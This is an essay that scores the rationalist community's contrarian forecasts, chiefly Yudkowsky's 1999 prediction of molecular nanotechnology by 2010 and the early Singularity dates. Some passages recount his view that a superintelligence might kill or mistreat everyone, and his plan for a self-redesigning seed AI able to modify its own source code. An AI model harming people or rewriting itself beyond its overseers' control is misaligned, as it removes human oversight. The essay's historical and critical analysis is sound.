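# The rationalist community's record on contrarian predictions and bets: nanotechnology, the Singularity, cryonics, cryptocurrency and FTX

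## The rationalist community and how a contrarian forecast is scored

The rationalist community is a loose network of people and organisations that formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Its members try to hold accurate beliefs and act on them effectively, drawing on probability theory and psychological research into bias. Many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Outsiders know the community chiefly for its early warnings that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, which its leading writers made when few computer scientists paid attention to the idea.

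The community held unusual beliefs about more than AI. Some of the same people expected molecular manufacturing, which they usually called nanotechnology, by about 2010. This meant building objects atom by atom with programmable machines. Some expected the Singularity, the moment when smarter-than-human intelligence arrives and change becomes too fast for humans to predict, at around the same date. Members recommended cryonics, which preserves a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Some urged others to buy Bitcoin, and some relied on Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022. Most of these positions were contrarian, meaning that most relevant experts or informed people rejected or ignored them at the time. Trust in FTX fits that description poorly, since professional investors trusted it too.

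The rationalist community's correct contrarian predictions may show that it was good at finding neglected truths, or it may have held so many unusual views that one was bound to be right.

### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The community's earliest origin is a 1990s mailing list run by the Extropy Institute. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *A double feature on the Extropians*, describes the Extropians as techno-optimist libertarians and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing). Two graduate students with no money had founded the institute, and one of them recalls in the Roots of Progress newsletter that he later ran the leading cryonics organisation for a decade. Another early subscriber no longer remembers how he found the list, but writes in *My recollection of how this all got started* that he is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved".

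On that list, a young Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that most people could not think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew. He started a separate list, SL4 (for Shock Level Four), for the most shocking material. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in July 2000 and at first planned to build a superhuman AI itself.

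The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other main author. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Ruben Bloom, 2019) describes its general theme as how to move one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky left in early 2009 to found LessWrong, a community blog that he seeded with his daily essays, known as the Sequences. Some of the first users came from SL4, according to *History of Less Wrong*. Scott Alexander, who had been a LessWrong regular, opened Slate Star Codex in February 2013. LessWrong declined in 2015 and 2016, until a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017.

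The score depends partly on when the forecasts were made. The boldest dates for nanotechnology and the Singularity come from the Extropian and SL4 years, before the Sequences were written. The SL4 veteran remembers the group's reasoning then as "garbage". A defender of the community can fairly say that LessWrong was an attempt to correct the habits behind the early failed predictions, though a critic can answer that the same man led both efforts.

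Five names come up repeatedly. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, founded LessWrong and is the community's best-known voice on AI risk. Hanson debated him at length about how AI would arrive. Alexander is a Bay Area psychiatrist who writes under a pen name. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, is one of the few people in any field who publish a record of their own forecasts and bets, which he does in *Prediction Markets*. Wei Dai took part in the Extropians list and still hosts an index to it. Tabarrok names him and two other members as likely candidates for the unknown inventor of Bitcoin.

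Effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, overlaps heavily with the rationalist community but is distinct from it. Plenty of effective altruists give to malaria charities and have never cared about nanotechnology, and some rationalists want nothing to do with organised altruism. The SL4 veteran was lukewarm about it until effective altruism began, in his words, to "eat AI safety". The two movements were also linked by funding, as when Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruist world, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 while recording strong reservations about MIRI's technical research. The distinction matters most for FTX, because Bankman-Fried was a major funder of effective altruism, and whether his failure counts against the rationalists depends on where one draws the line between the two movements.

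### Foresight or a stock of long shots

Dylan Matthews, a former sceptic, makes the case for the community's foresight in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). When he attended an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, he expected talk of bed nets, but most conversations were about AI. He wrote an article warning that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the world's poor. He now thinks he was plainly wrong. The people he met there included Chris Olah, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, who later founded the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews also cites more recent forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, from the same circles, who predicted the course of AI in 2025 closely. Their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue.

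Matthews discloses that he works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he is not a neutral judge. But his admission contradicts a view he had published earlier, which gives it some weight. The bigger limit is that all the successes he cites concern AI. They are good evidence that these people understood AI better than he did, but much weaker evidence that they can spot neglected truths in medicine or finance. Yudkowsky made the wider claim in 2009, when he wrote of a "correct contrarian cluster", people who are right on several questions where most others are wrong. Matthews concedes that the same kind of speculation went badly wrong in the Extropians' forecasts.

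The rival explanation is that a group can become famous for a correct prediction without any special insight. If it backs ten unrelated claims, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one does prove true, the group will be famous for it.

Rationalists may also be drawn to such claims whether or not they are likely to be true. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*, warned LessWrong's readers that clever people like to set themselves apart by rejecting the simple view for a subtler one, and that still cleverer people set themselves apart from that group, often by returning to something near the simple view. For example, a child knows that death is bad, a sophisticate finds hidden benefits in it, and a transhumanist says that it is bad after all. Alexander agreed with the transhumanist about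 death, but on global warming he sided with the middle group, and he suspected that sceptics about it were more common in his own crowd than among college professors. He argued that a position's place in this pattern is no evidence of whether it is true, and that people who greatly enjoy holding an opinion should check it twice.

The two explanations can both be true. Someone who backs ten claims at 10% each, when everyone else puts them at 1%, is taking long shots and may also be showing real foresight. The test of foresight is whether the claims come true more often than outsiders expected and about as often as the backer predicted.

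### Five questions for a forecast

Scoring a contrarian forecast fairly means asking the same things every time, whether it turned out well or badly:

1. What exactly did the person claim, and by what date?
2. What probability did they give it?
3. What did informed outsiders believe at the time?
4. What did people stake on it, and how many of them did so?
5. What happened, and did it happen for the reason given?

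Exact wording matters because a vague claim is hard to prove wrong. *Kurzweil's predictions* points out that when the inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions, he read nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. That could be spin, hindsight, or a sincere memory of what he had meant, and nobody else can tell which. Independent graders have trouble too. When Holden Karnofsky (2022) published *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, a reader immediately objected to the scoring of a 1949 prediction by the novelist Robert Heinlein. Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years from then, and the scoring marked him wrong even though Yuri Gagarin flew in 1961.

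A forecast's timing should be scored separately from its claim about what is possible. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that past futurists who respected known physics predicted what would become technically possible far better than educated opinion did, but were often too optimistic about when. This is one researcher's impression from reading old predictions, not a systematic survey. It still gives a rough base rate (how often claims of a given kind turn out true), which appears to be considerably higher for claims that something will be possible one day than for claims that it will be possible by a set date, such as 2010.

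The difficulty of a forecast depends on what outsiders expected. A forecast that every engineer would have made earns no credit, and forecasters can inflate their scores by adding many safe predictions or by counting one trend several times, such as by listing faster laptops, faster supercomputers and faster phones separately. AI was difficult to forecast by this standard. Matthews notes that even most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning would go.

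A bet here means anything people commit on the strength of a claim: money, years of work, reputation or trust. Agreeing with a blog post commits none of these, so if one member makes the large commitment of moving their career into AI safety while a thousand others only agree, the community has mostly not made the bet.

The AI case shows why a forecast's reasons need checking. In a debate with Hanson in late 2008, Yudkowsky pictured a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to build a program that could rewrite itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated content. Ben Garfinkel (2022) argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that the following decade, with its huge models and datasets, fitted Hanson's side better. Yudkowsky thinks he came off better than Hanson. Whoever is right, "AI will matter enormously" and "a small team will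 build it with little computing power" are separate forecasts, and being right about the first does not make the second correct.

### Why a failed forecast may be no error

Suppose that in 2000 Ana gives a new kind of battery a 10% chance of being on sale by 2010. A share in the project costs $100 and pays $2,000 if the battery is on sale by then, or nothing if it isn't. The share's expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability, is 0.1 × $2,000 = $200. Ana therefore expects to gain $100 on average, and she buys one share. The battery is not on sale by 2010, so she loses her $100.

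The failure doesn't show that she made a mistake, because she had said the battery would probably fail. It counts more against the forecast of her friend Ben, who had put the chance of success at 90%, since the failure was nine times likelier on her forecast than on his. Losing the $100 doesn't show that the purchase was foolish either. It was a high-variance bet, one with a wide spread of results, and if her estimate was right, it would lose nine times in ten. A bad bet can also win. If the true chance had been 2%, the share would have been worth only $40, too little to justify paying $100, but one buyer in fifty would still have made a large profit.

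We can therefore learn little about Ana's forecasting from a single result. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, and it can only be measured over many forecasts. If Ana is perfectly calibrated and gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, there is about a 35% chance that none of them happens, so ten failures would be unremarkable. For thirty such events the chance is about 4%, so thirty failures would be a reason to doubt her probabilities.

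Forecasters can defend a failed prediction as a long shot with a good payoff only if they gave it a low probability beforehand. Someone who wrote in 1999 that an outcome was nearly certain cannot use that defense in 2011. Garfinkel similarly complains that Yudkowsky tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Many early claims gave a date but no probability, so a reader has to judge the confidence from the tone, which makes the score less certain.

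### Whose forecast, and which forecasts

"The rationalists predicted it" can mean that one leader predicted it, that the median respondent to a survey of LessWrong readers expected it, or that an organisation spent money as if it would happen. These often differ. The 2008 debate is hard to score because Overcoming Bias's two main writers took opposite sides, so some rationalist would have been right however AI had developed.

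It is also unclear who belongs to the group. An early snapshot of Overcoming Bias lists 21 contributors, including the economist Justin Wolfers, whom few people would count as a rationalist today, and Hal Finney, an Extropian who is another of Tabarrok's three candidates for the inventor of Bitcoin. The Extropy Institute's co-founder states as fact that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin, but nobody has established who did. People tend to credit a group for its members' successes in this way, but to blame individuals for the failures. A consistent scorer has to use the same level for hits and misses, whether that is the person, the membership or the institution.

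Yudkowsky was about twenty when he finished the essay with his nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel grants that using the forecast may be unfair, but he uses it because the belief so closely resembled Yudkowsky's present one about AI, because Yudkowsky had already thought a lot about the subject, and because he doesn't consider twenty all that young. He also understands that the same fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute. The forecast therefore seems fair evidence about Yudkowsky and the early institute, but it is a poor guide to what someone who joined LessWrong in 2012 believed.

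Garfinkel says that his examples are "cherry-picked" and that a fuller survey would leave a better impression, while Matthews starts with people whose bet on AI had already succeeded. Both choices of cases are exposed to a selection effect, the distortion that comes from picking cases for their outcome or fame, and averaging the two would not remove it. Nanotechnology, cryonics, Bitcoin and FTX are also famous cases. Counting the successes among them doesn't give a hit rate for the community, because nobody knows how many forgotten predictions should also be counted.

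A better sample would come from a list of forecasts chosen before anyone looked at the results. In March 2001 an Extropian, Randy Smith, asked for volunteers to search the list's archive for failed predictions. He had tried it himself but found the search tool too slow. Greg Burch (2001), replying in *Volunteers search extropian archives for bad predictions?*, instead offered his own forecasts for 2000 to 2015. He judged himself over-optimistic on space, a little too cautious on computers, and "spot-on" in medicine and biotechnology, though more than fourteen years of the forecast period remained. The archive is now easier to search. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* opened with about 130,000 messages. Tabarrok has reviewed the dates that seven Extropians, including Drexler, predicted in 1995 for developments such as indefinite lifespans. Such a set is better evidence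 than a collection of anecdotes, because the forecasters committed themselves before anyone knew the outcomes.

Single cases can still show how a forecaster treats a miss. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu found that the poor predictors he examined did not seriously review their errors and used a few lucky hits to promote their next predictions. The relatively accurate ones understood their subject deeply and tended to have learned from earlier mistakes. Garfinkel found no public sign that Yudkowsky had taken his early misses into account, though he admits that he had not read everything.

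## Nanotechnology by 2010

The Extropians used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular manufacturing, an idea they took from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. It is far more ambitious than most of what people now call nanotechnology, which is chemistry and materials science at a very small scale, such as sunscreen particles and drug capsules. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular manufacturing by about 2010, and he expected people to destroy humanity with it soon afterwards unless a superintelligent AI arrived first. He gave odds as well as dates, so this is one of the easier early forecasts to score.

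### Drexler's proposal

Drexler set out the idea in a 1981 scientific paper, a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), and a technical one, *Nanosystems* (1992), all of which the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* lists. In ordinary chemistry, huge numbers of molecules collide at random. A chemist can make one reaction far more likely than the others by choosing the ingredients and the temperature, but can't pick up one molecule and attach it at one spot. Drexler proposed doing this mechanically, with a tiny arm that would press a reactive molecule against the chosen place on a workpiece so that a bond formed only there. This is positional assembly, and Drexler called a general-purpose machine for doing it an assembler. *Nanosystems* supports the proposal with calculations for stiff, diamond-like gears, bearings and arms, which nobody had built.

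A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. If it added one carbon atom every second, it would take about 1.6 billion years to assemble a millionth of a gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms. A machine a million times faster would still need 1,600 years. Assemblers could get around this by building more assemblers. If each one copied itself every day, a single assembler would become about a billion after thirty days and about a billion billion after sixty. *Paths to the Singularity*, an essay from the same circles as the Extropians, predicts that people could then direct the assemblers to build "essentially anything that can be designed", and that the assemblers would produce computing power almost instantly.

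Self-copying machines also frightened people. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler used the phrase "grey goo" for what might happen if a replicating assembler went out of control and turned the living world into copies of itself. According to his encyclopedia biography, *K. Eric Drexler*, he later argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators. A factory could make the parts for another factory without containing any machine that could survive outside it.

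Yudkowsky agreed that accidents were avoidable, telling the Extropians in November 1999 that any "half-sane designer" could build systems that were not vulnerable to the grey goo problem. He was worried about war instead. He had been reading histories of the two world wars and concluded that countries in a serious war use every weapon they have.

### The forecast and its odds

The best-known version of this prediction comes from a 1999 essay by Yudkowsky, which Garfinkel quotes at length. Yudkowsky believed Drexler's rough estimate at the time was 2013, and his own guess was "no later than 2010". He considered deliberate misuse of nanotechnology virtually certain, so he badly wanted the Singularity to come first.

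Yudkowsky (1999) seems less confident in a longer document, *The Plan to Singularity*. There he put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance on its arriving between 2007 and 2015, with 2012 as the halfway point. He had started from the 2015 date that Drexler gave *Wired* in 1995 and adjusted it for later developments. He added that recent breakthroughs and investments might have moved the halfway point to "2010, or earlier", and elsewhere in the document he worried that the deadline might be closer to 2005. A fair assessment has to count both texts, since 2010 was the latest date in one and roughly an even bet in the other.

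Yudkowsky called these "Current Rate No Singularity" dates, meaning that each technology would arrive then if progress continued at its current pace and no other radical technology sped it up first. On the same basis he put AI at 2020, ten years too late to prevent a nanotechnological war. The plan was meant to close that gap by building AI between 2005 and 2010.

In a March 1999 email, in a passage that a list member called den Otter quoted back to him, Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". His most realistic estimate for nanowar was before 2015, and the earliest date he thought possible was 2003. The email doesn't quite support reading this as a 70% chance that nanotechnology would kill everyone between 2003 and 2015. He gave 2003 only as the earliest case, so he did not think the danger was spread evenly across the period. It is also unclear whether all of the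 70% came from nanotechnology, because in the same discussion he described how superintelligent beings would treat humans as a "fifty-fifty coinflip", in words that Billy Brown quoted the next day.

If the 30% already included the coin flip, and other good outcomes had a negligible chance, he must have given AI about a 60% chance of coming first. Half of that would end well and half would end with AI killing or mistreating everyone, leaving about 40% for nanowar and every other disaster. If "making it" only meant surviving until the Singularity, the whole 70% falls on nanowar and the other disasters. On either reading, he thought nanotechnology was a very large threat and that it was close, which fits with his expecting the technology by about 2010.

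Yudkowsky was less sure how the disaster would unfold. The plan describes powerful organisations racing to develop military uses, then blackmailing or attacking each other, while individuals try to seize control from inside. He thought nuclear war was unlikely because nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that nanoweapons lacked. But he admitted that he found it hard to visualise exactly how the descent into chaos would happen, and that he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or how long each would take. This is a big gap in a forecast of near-certain catastrophe, because how fast an attacker can act and whether defences appear first depend on those stages and their timing.

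Readers of the list noticed how extreme this was. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky overrated the danger of nanotechnology and underrated the danger of superintelligence, and suggested colonising Mars to escape. Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving even without early AI. Another member called the group "as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists". Someone replied that a Mars colony was indeed ludicrous, because a space habitat would be much cheaper.

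### What he wanted to do about it

Yudkowsky wrote that he intended to spend his life making the plan real. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space, designed in advance so that they could launch quickly once the technology existed. He also proposed designing an AI that would need enormous computing power, and waiting to run it until assemblers could build the hardware. The plan also included an Australian Backup Initiative to preserve knowledge of AI through a nuclear war. To get early access to assemblers, he suggested making sure that Zyvex, a company founded to develop them, knew who the Singularitarians were.

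The forecast's most important effect was to make building AI seem urgent. In the March email he asked whether his readers could now see why he was not "picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". In a message of January 2000 he was still arguing that without superintelligence a nanowar would wipe humanity out, and that AI could be ready sooner than the alternatives. If everyone will otherwise die within fifteen years, a coin flip on AI looks good. But the deadline turned out to be imaginary, which removed the best reason for accepting the coin flip. The forecast did more harm to his thinking than an idle prediction about gadgets would have, because it was the reason for treating caution about AI as a luxury. He later came to nearly the opposite view, that building superintelligence in a hurry is the most likely way for everyone to die.

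### Why he thought it was close

The 1999 essay gives several reasons, and most of them begin with something true.

Laboratories could already make any DNA sequence they wanted, and cells could turn DNA into proteins. Since proteins are molecular machines, Yudkowsky argued that 100K of information sent back from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that "would give us nanotechnology overnight". He may have been right, but nobody had that information, and finding it was the entire problem. Predicting the shape into which a protein will fold remained a major unsolved problem until DeepMind's AlphaFold made great progress on it in 2020, and designing a protein that would start the construction of an assembler is much harder.

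Making proteins was also less simple than the argument implied. In June 1999, Gina Miller explained to Yudkowsky, in an exchange preserved in his reply, that chemists could efficiently make chains of fewer than about fifty amino acids. A protein of about 500 had to be grown in a living system, with yields that varied enormously, and almost always needed a lot of purification. So he had some warning that the phrase "arbitrary proteins" was optimistic.

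He also pointed to microscopes that could move single atoms. IBM researchers had spelled out their company's name in xenon atoms in 1989, and by 1999 scientists could form a chemical bond with a probe. These were real steps towards positional assembly, and critics who had doubted that mechanical force could make a bond were wrong. The mistake was to treat a demonstration as nearly a manufacturing process. Those experiments used large, delicate machines to manipulate a few atoms on extremely cold surfaces. Because the probe could not build another probe, the time needed for each atom remained a problem that a faster microscope would not have solved.

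The trend line is the weakest of Yudkowsky's arguments. He recalled a graph of the smallest size at which people could manipulate materials, which reached the atomic scale in about 2035. He couldn't check the date because the web page had vanished. He reasoned that the graph was too pessimistic because it predated the scanning tunnelling microscope and the xenon atoms, so he brought his own date forward by 25 years. But by that reasoning, people had already reached the atomic scale in 1989, and molecular manufacturing had not come with it. He should have concluded that the smallest thing anyone can move is a bad guide to when they can build complicated objects.

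He called the "artificial atom" the surest sign that nanotechnology was imminent. An artificial atom, or quantum dot, is a tiny piece of material that confines electrons so tightly that they take on separate energy levels, as they do in an atom. Quantum dots did become useful, for example in some televisions. But each one typically consists of thousands of ordinary atoms, and making them doesn't let anyone choose where each atom goes.

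All of these facts moved the date earlier. Yudkowsky took an estimate from Drexler, the field's leading enthusiast, and moved it earlier whenever there was good news. He doesn't seem to have moved it later to account for the steps that nobody knew how to do. A mailing list message from July 1999 quotes what appear to be his figures, which still put nanotechnology at 2015.

### What other people believed

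Drexler's critics thought his assemblers would never work. The most prominent was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. He argued that controlling a reaction means controlling several atoms at once, and that the manipulators, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also stick to whatever they were holding and be unable to release it.

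The two men debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He pointed to enzymes and to ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, which do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and that living things can't make steel or a silicon crystal, so assemblers that relied on enzymes could never make most of what Drexler had promised. Drexler said his factories would use machinery instead of enzymes to guide reactive molecules together. Smalley thought this ignored how chemistry works, and ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of scaring children.

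Drexler's argument about fingers is more convincing, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's point about water is stronger, because Drexler used biology to show that molecular machines are possible, then proposed machines that would work in conditions where biology doesn't. The calculations in *Nanosystems* were meant to show that machines could work in those conditions, but no experiment had tested a complete system.

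The US National Academies considered the question in 2006 while reviewing the government's nanotechnology programme. They accepted that theoretical calculations could be made for such systems, but concluded that the systems' eventual speed, error rates and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" (quoted in *K. Eric Drexler*). They recommended funding researchers who could connect the models to experiments. Their assessment was much kinder to Drexler than Smalley's, but it is incompatible with a confident date, since nobody can say when a machine will arrive without knowing how well it can work.

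Many enthusiasts remained confident anyway. In a 2005 article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, self-described experts on advanced nanotechnology felt safe in stating that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely. They declined to say when human-level AI would arrive, if ever, because they weren't experts on it. Twenty years later, AI has transformed the software industry and there are still no assemblers. Ray Kurzweil went further in a film, predicting intelligent nanorobots throughout human bodies and brains on the way to a Singularity in 2045. Soft Machines' *Coming soon (or not)* described the film with a fairly obvious lack of conviction.

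Drexler's supporters attribute the delay to neglect within the field. Josh Hall, author of *Nanofuture*, argued on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, that nanotechnology had repeated the history of AI. AI researchers stopped trying to build machines that could learn skills and programmed the skills in directly, and nanotechnologists similarly neglected atomically precise manufacturing. The argument has some merit. The US government has spent over a billion dollars in most years since the mid-2000s on research labeled nanotechnology, but very little of it went to assemblers. Machine learning eventually became the dominant approach in AI, so a neglected idea can come back. But Hall's account doesn't excuse the missed dates, because a forecaster also has to predict whether anyone will fund the work, and Yudkowsky had counted the announced investments as a reason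 to expect nanotechnology sooner.

### What people can build now

Researchers can now place atoms far more usefully than IBM did in 1989, but they work mostly in silicon, while Drexler's designs centred on diamond. In 2025 a team at the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described an 11-qubit quantum processor made with phosphorus atoms positioned in silicon using a scanning tunnelling microscope. This is atomic-scale engineering, but it produces a small number of very valuable devices and uses a large machine that can't copy itself. Zyvex's successor, Zyvex Labs, has also worked on atomically precise patterning of silicon.

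Other researchers have come closer to programmable construction by using DNA. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed that short pieces of DNA could fold a long strand into almost any chosen flat shape, a technique called DNA origami. Researchers have since made boxes, hinges and moving arms. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's laboratory at New York University built a small assembly line in which a DNA walker passed three stations and could collect a gold particle at each, which gave eight possible products. Researchers can program what these systems make, as Drexler wanted. But the parts mostly find their places by random motion in water, and the products are soft structures made largely of DNA. Nobody has built an artificial assembler that can make copies of itself from simple chemicals and then make a wide range of other things.

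The Foresight Institute's Feynman Grand Prize is a convenient test of the original vision. Since the 1990s the institute has offered $250,000 to whoever first builds both a robotic arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide and a device that adds two 8-bit numbers and fits inside a cube 50 nanometres wide. As of 2025 nobody had won the prize, although winning it requires much less than building a self-copying factory.

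### How badly the forecast missed

The prediction of nanotechnology "no later than 2010" was wrong. The plan's odds put the halfway point at 2012, which made reaching 2010 without nanotechnology slightly more likely than not, so that failure alone is almost no evidence against them. Reaching 2020 without it is strong evidence against them, because Yudkowsky had given only 5% in total to dates before 2002 or after 2020. A sceptic who gave a 50% chance of no assemblers by 2020 assigned at least ten times as much probability to what happened.

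He can't defend the forecast as a long shot with a large payoff, because he didn't call it one. He could say that he was only projecting the current rate of progress and that progress slowed, but this is only a partial defence, because he had just revised his dates on the grounds that progress was speeding up. The extinction forecast is harder to judge. It failed because assemblers, which it depended on, never arrived, so its failure doesn't show how dangerous they would have been or prove Den Otter and Brown right about the danger.

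People still dispute whether Drexler's machines could ever work, and Yudkowsky remains optimistic. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that algae are already solar-powered factories a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes read instructions and build whatever protein the instructions specify. A commenter in *For FAI*, a LessWrong discussion about whether to keep using nanotechnology in arguments about AI, similarly argues that physics must allow self-assembling molecular machinery because life exists.

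Another commenter there recalled reading in the 1980s that medicine would overtake ageing within his lifetime, and complained that many cryonicists had staked their futures on a fantasy technology. His disappointment is good evidence that the predicted dates were wrong, but weak evidence about whether the technology is physically possible.

Living cells show that programmable, self-copying molecular machines don't break any law of nature. But ribosomes only make proteins, and *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* itself says that they are universal only for the building blocks of life. Cells also depend on water and on the constant jostling of molecules, whereas Drexler's rigid machines would have to work in spite of that jostling. It seems very likely that people will one day design molecular factories that do much more than cells can. But nobody has shown that those factories could make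 nearly anything, quickly and with few errors, which is the claim that made nanotechnology look like something that could end the world in 2010.

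## Early dates for the Singularity

The nanotechnology forecast had convinced Yudkowsky that AI was urgent, and by 2001 he thought he could build it within about seven years. The Singularity Institute, which he had founded in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, guessed that its own AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Nobody built such an AI in that period. The institute also predicted how people would build AI and how much it would matter, and those predictions should be judged separately.

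### Vinge's window

The rationalist community inherited its first date range for the Singularity from Vernor Vinge, a novelist who also taught computer science. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that humans outpaced the animals because they can imagine the results of their actions, which solves problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought machines that think much faster than humans would open a similar gap, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

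In *The Spike*, Damien Broderick connected the same range to some optimists' suspicion that computers only a hundred or a thousand times better than existing ones could mimic a human mind. If computing power doubles every two years, a hundredfold improvement takes about thirteen years and a thousandfold about twenty. Counting from 1993, that gives 2006 to 2013, so the rest of Vinge's window, which now has four years left, allowed some time for slower progress or for writing the software.

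### How 2035 became 2008

Yudkowsky's early argument also started from hardware. In November 1996 he told the Extropians that computing power doubles every two years, and that once computers are doing the research it will double every two *subjective* years, as the machines experience them. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so computing power becomes infinite four years after the machines match human researchers. Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument about the doubling. He was right to ask, because the sum holds only if everything else speeds up along with the researchers, and a chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think.

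Yudkowsky used a similar model in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay of the same year. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives his result as 2021.

Over the next few years Yudkowsky came to see the date as something he could change. When a list member asked in September 1999 where his figure of 2020 came from, he said AI researchers would need that long to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". He wanted to finish by 2005. A month later, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described the timeline he hoped for. Little would happen until July 2007, when the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would borrow the world's spare computing power for a day. A press release would announce that it was testing an AI, in so much jargon that nobody would notice what was going on. On 1 January 2000 he announced his plan, with a target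 date of 2010.

By January 2001, a list member named Jim Fehlinger had noticed that the predicted date kept moving earlier. He recalled that it had started at 2035, moved to 2025 and was now 2008, before he would have paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky advised him to keep up the payments because the range still went up to 2020, but said that 2025 was now "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" and that Fehlinger could rely on that.

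His main reason for the change was that he had stopped imagining the Singularity as the work of the whole human race and had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also lowered his estimate of the computing power that human-level intelligence needs by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Brain cells fire at most about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain uses billions of them mainly to make up for their slowness, and that a fast computer could do the same work with far less computing power. Finally, he thought nanotechnology had progressed much faster than he had expected.

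If computing power doubles every two years, changing the estimate of how much is needed by a factor of 1,000 moves the predicted date by about 20 years. A factor of 10,000 moves it by about 27 years, which is enough to explain the whole shift from 2035 to 2008. The estimate rested on a theory about the brain that nobody had tested by building anything.

Yudkowsky's 2008 date was a forecast, not only a target. In the 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, he wrote that he did not project a date but had a "target date". He would have liked 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of reaching it if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. But he had told Fehlinger when he *expected* the Singularity, and the institute called its dates a best guess. In January 2002 he still gave 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that he had started from his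 real guess of 2008 to 2015 and widened it until an earlier or later date didn't seem very likely.

### The plan behind the date

Yudkowsky's 2000 plan was more ambitious than the institute's later one, and in some ways more realistic. He wanted to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He thought a mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with a realistic budget, so he proposed to release the core of the system as open-source software and let an industry grow around it, as one had around the Linux operating system.

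The industry needed something to sell, and Yudkowsky thought AI investors had already made the mistake of trying to replace human experts. He proposed AI as a programming tool instead. It would start as an intelligent debugger and gradually acquire some common sense about programs, which would make software cheaper to write. He compared human programmers to blind painters, because evolution had given them no special brain area for code, and called source code the natural domain of AI. His model was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done inventive things in game-playing and circuit design.

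By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note calling much of this obsolete. About a year earlier he had considered the job too big for any single project. He now planned for a small private research team to build the seed AI in three stages, because he believed he understood the problem better and would need fewer resources. The institute already had a date for finishing, but in a message of early 2001 about its next steps, he wrote that it still had to obtain tax-exempt status, work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, raise money and hire the engineers.

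It did start work on a programming language, Flare, which it launched in July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Flare was meant to store programs as XML, a format of labelled text that other programs can easily read and change. In KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky explained that this would let an AI examine and modify its own source code. In the foreword to *Goals of Flare* (2001), headed "Earth needs Flare", the institute promised solutions to problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". In its overview of the project from the same year, it hoped to write the first line of code in late August. There it was more modest about the link to AI, claiming only that existing tools were inadequate and that building AI without such a language probably wouldn't be easy.

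According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia article, the institute abandoned Flare as it turned to Friendly AI, the problem of making a powerful AI that is good for people. AI researchers went on to do most of their work in Python, an ordinary language that already existed in 2001 and was one of Flare's inspirations.

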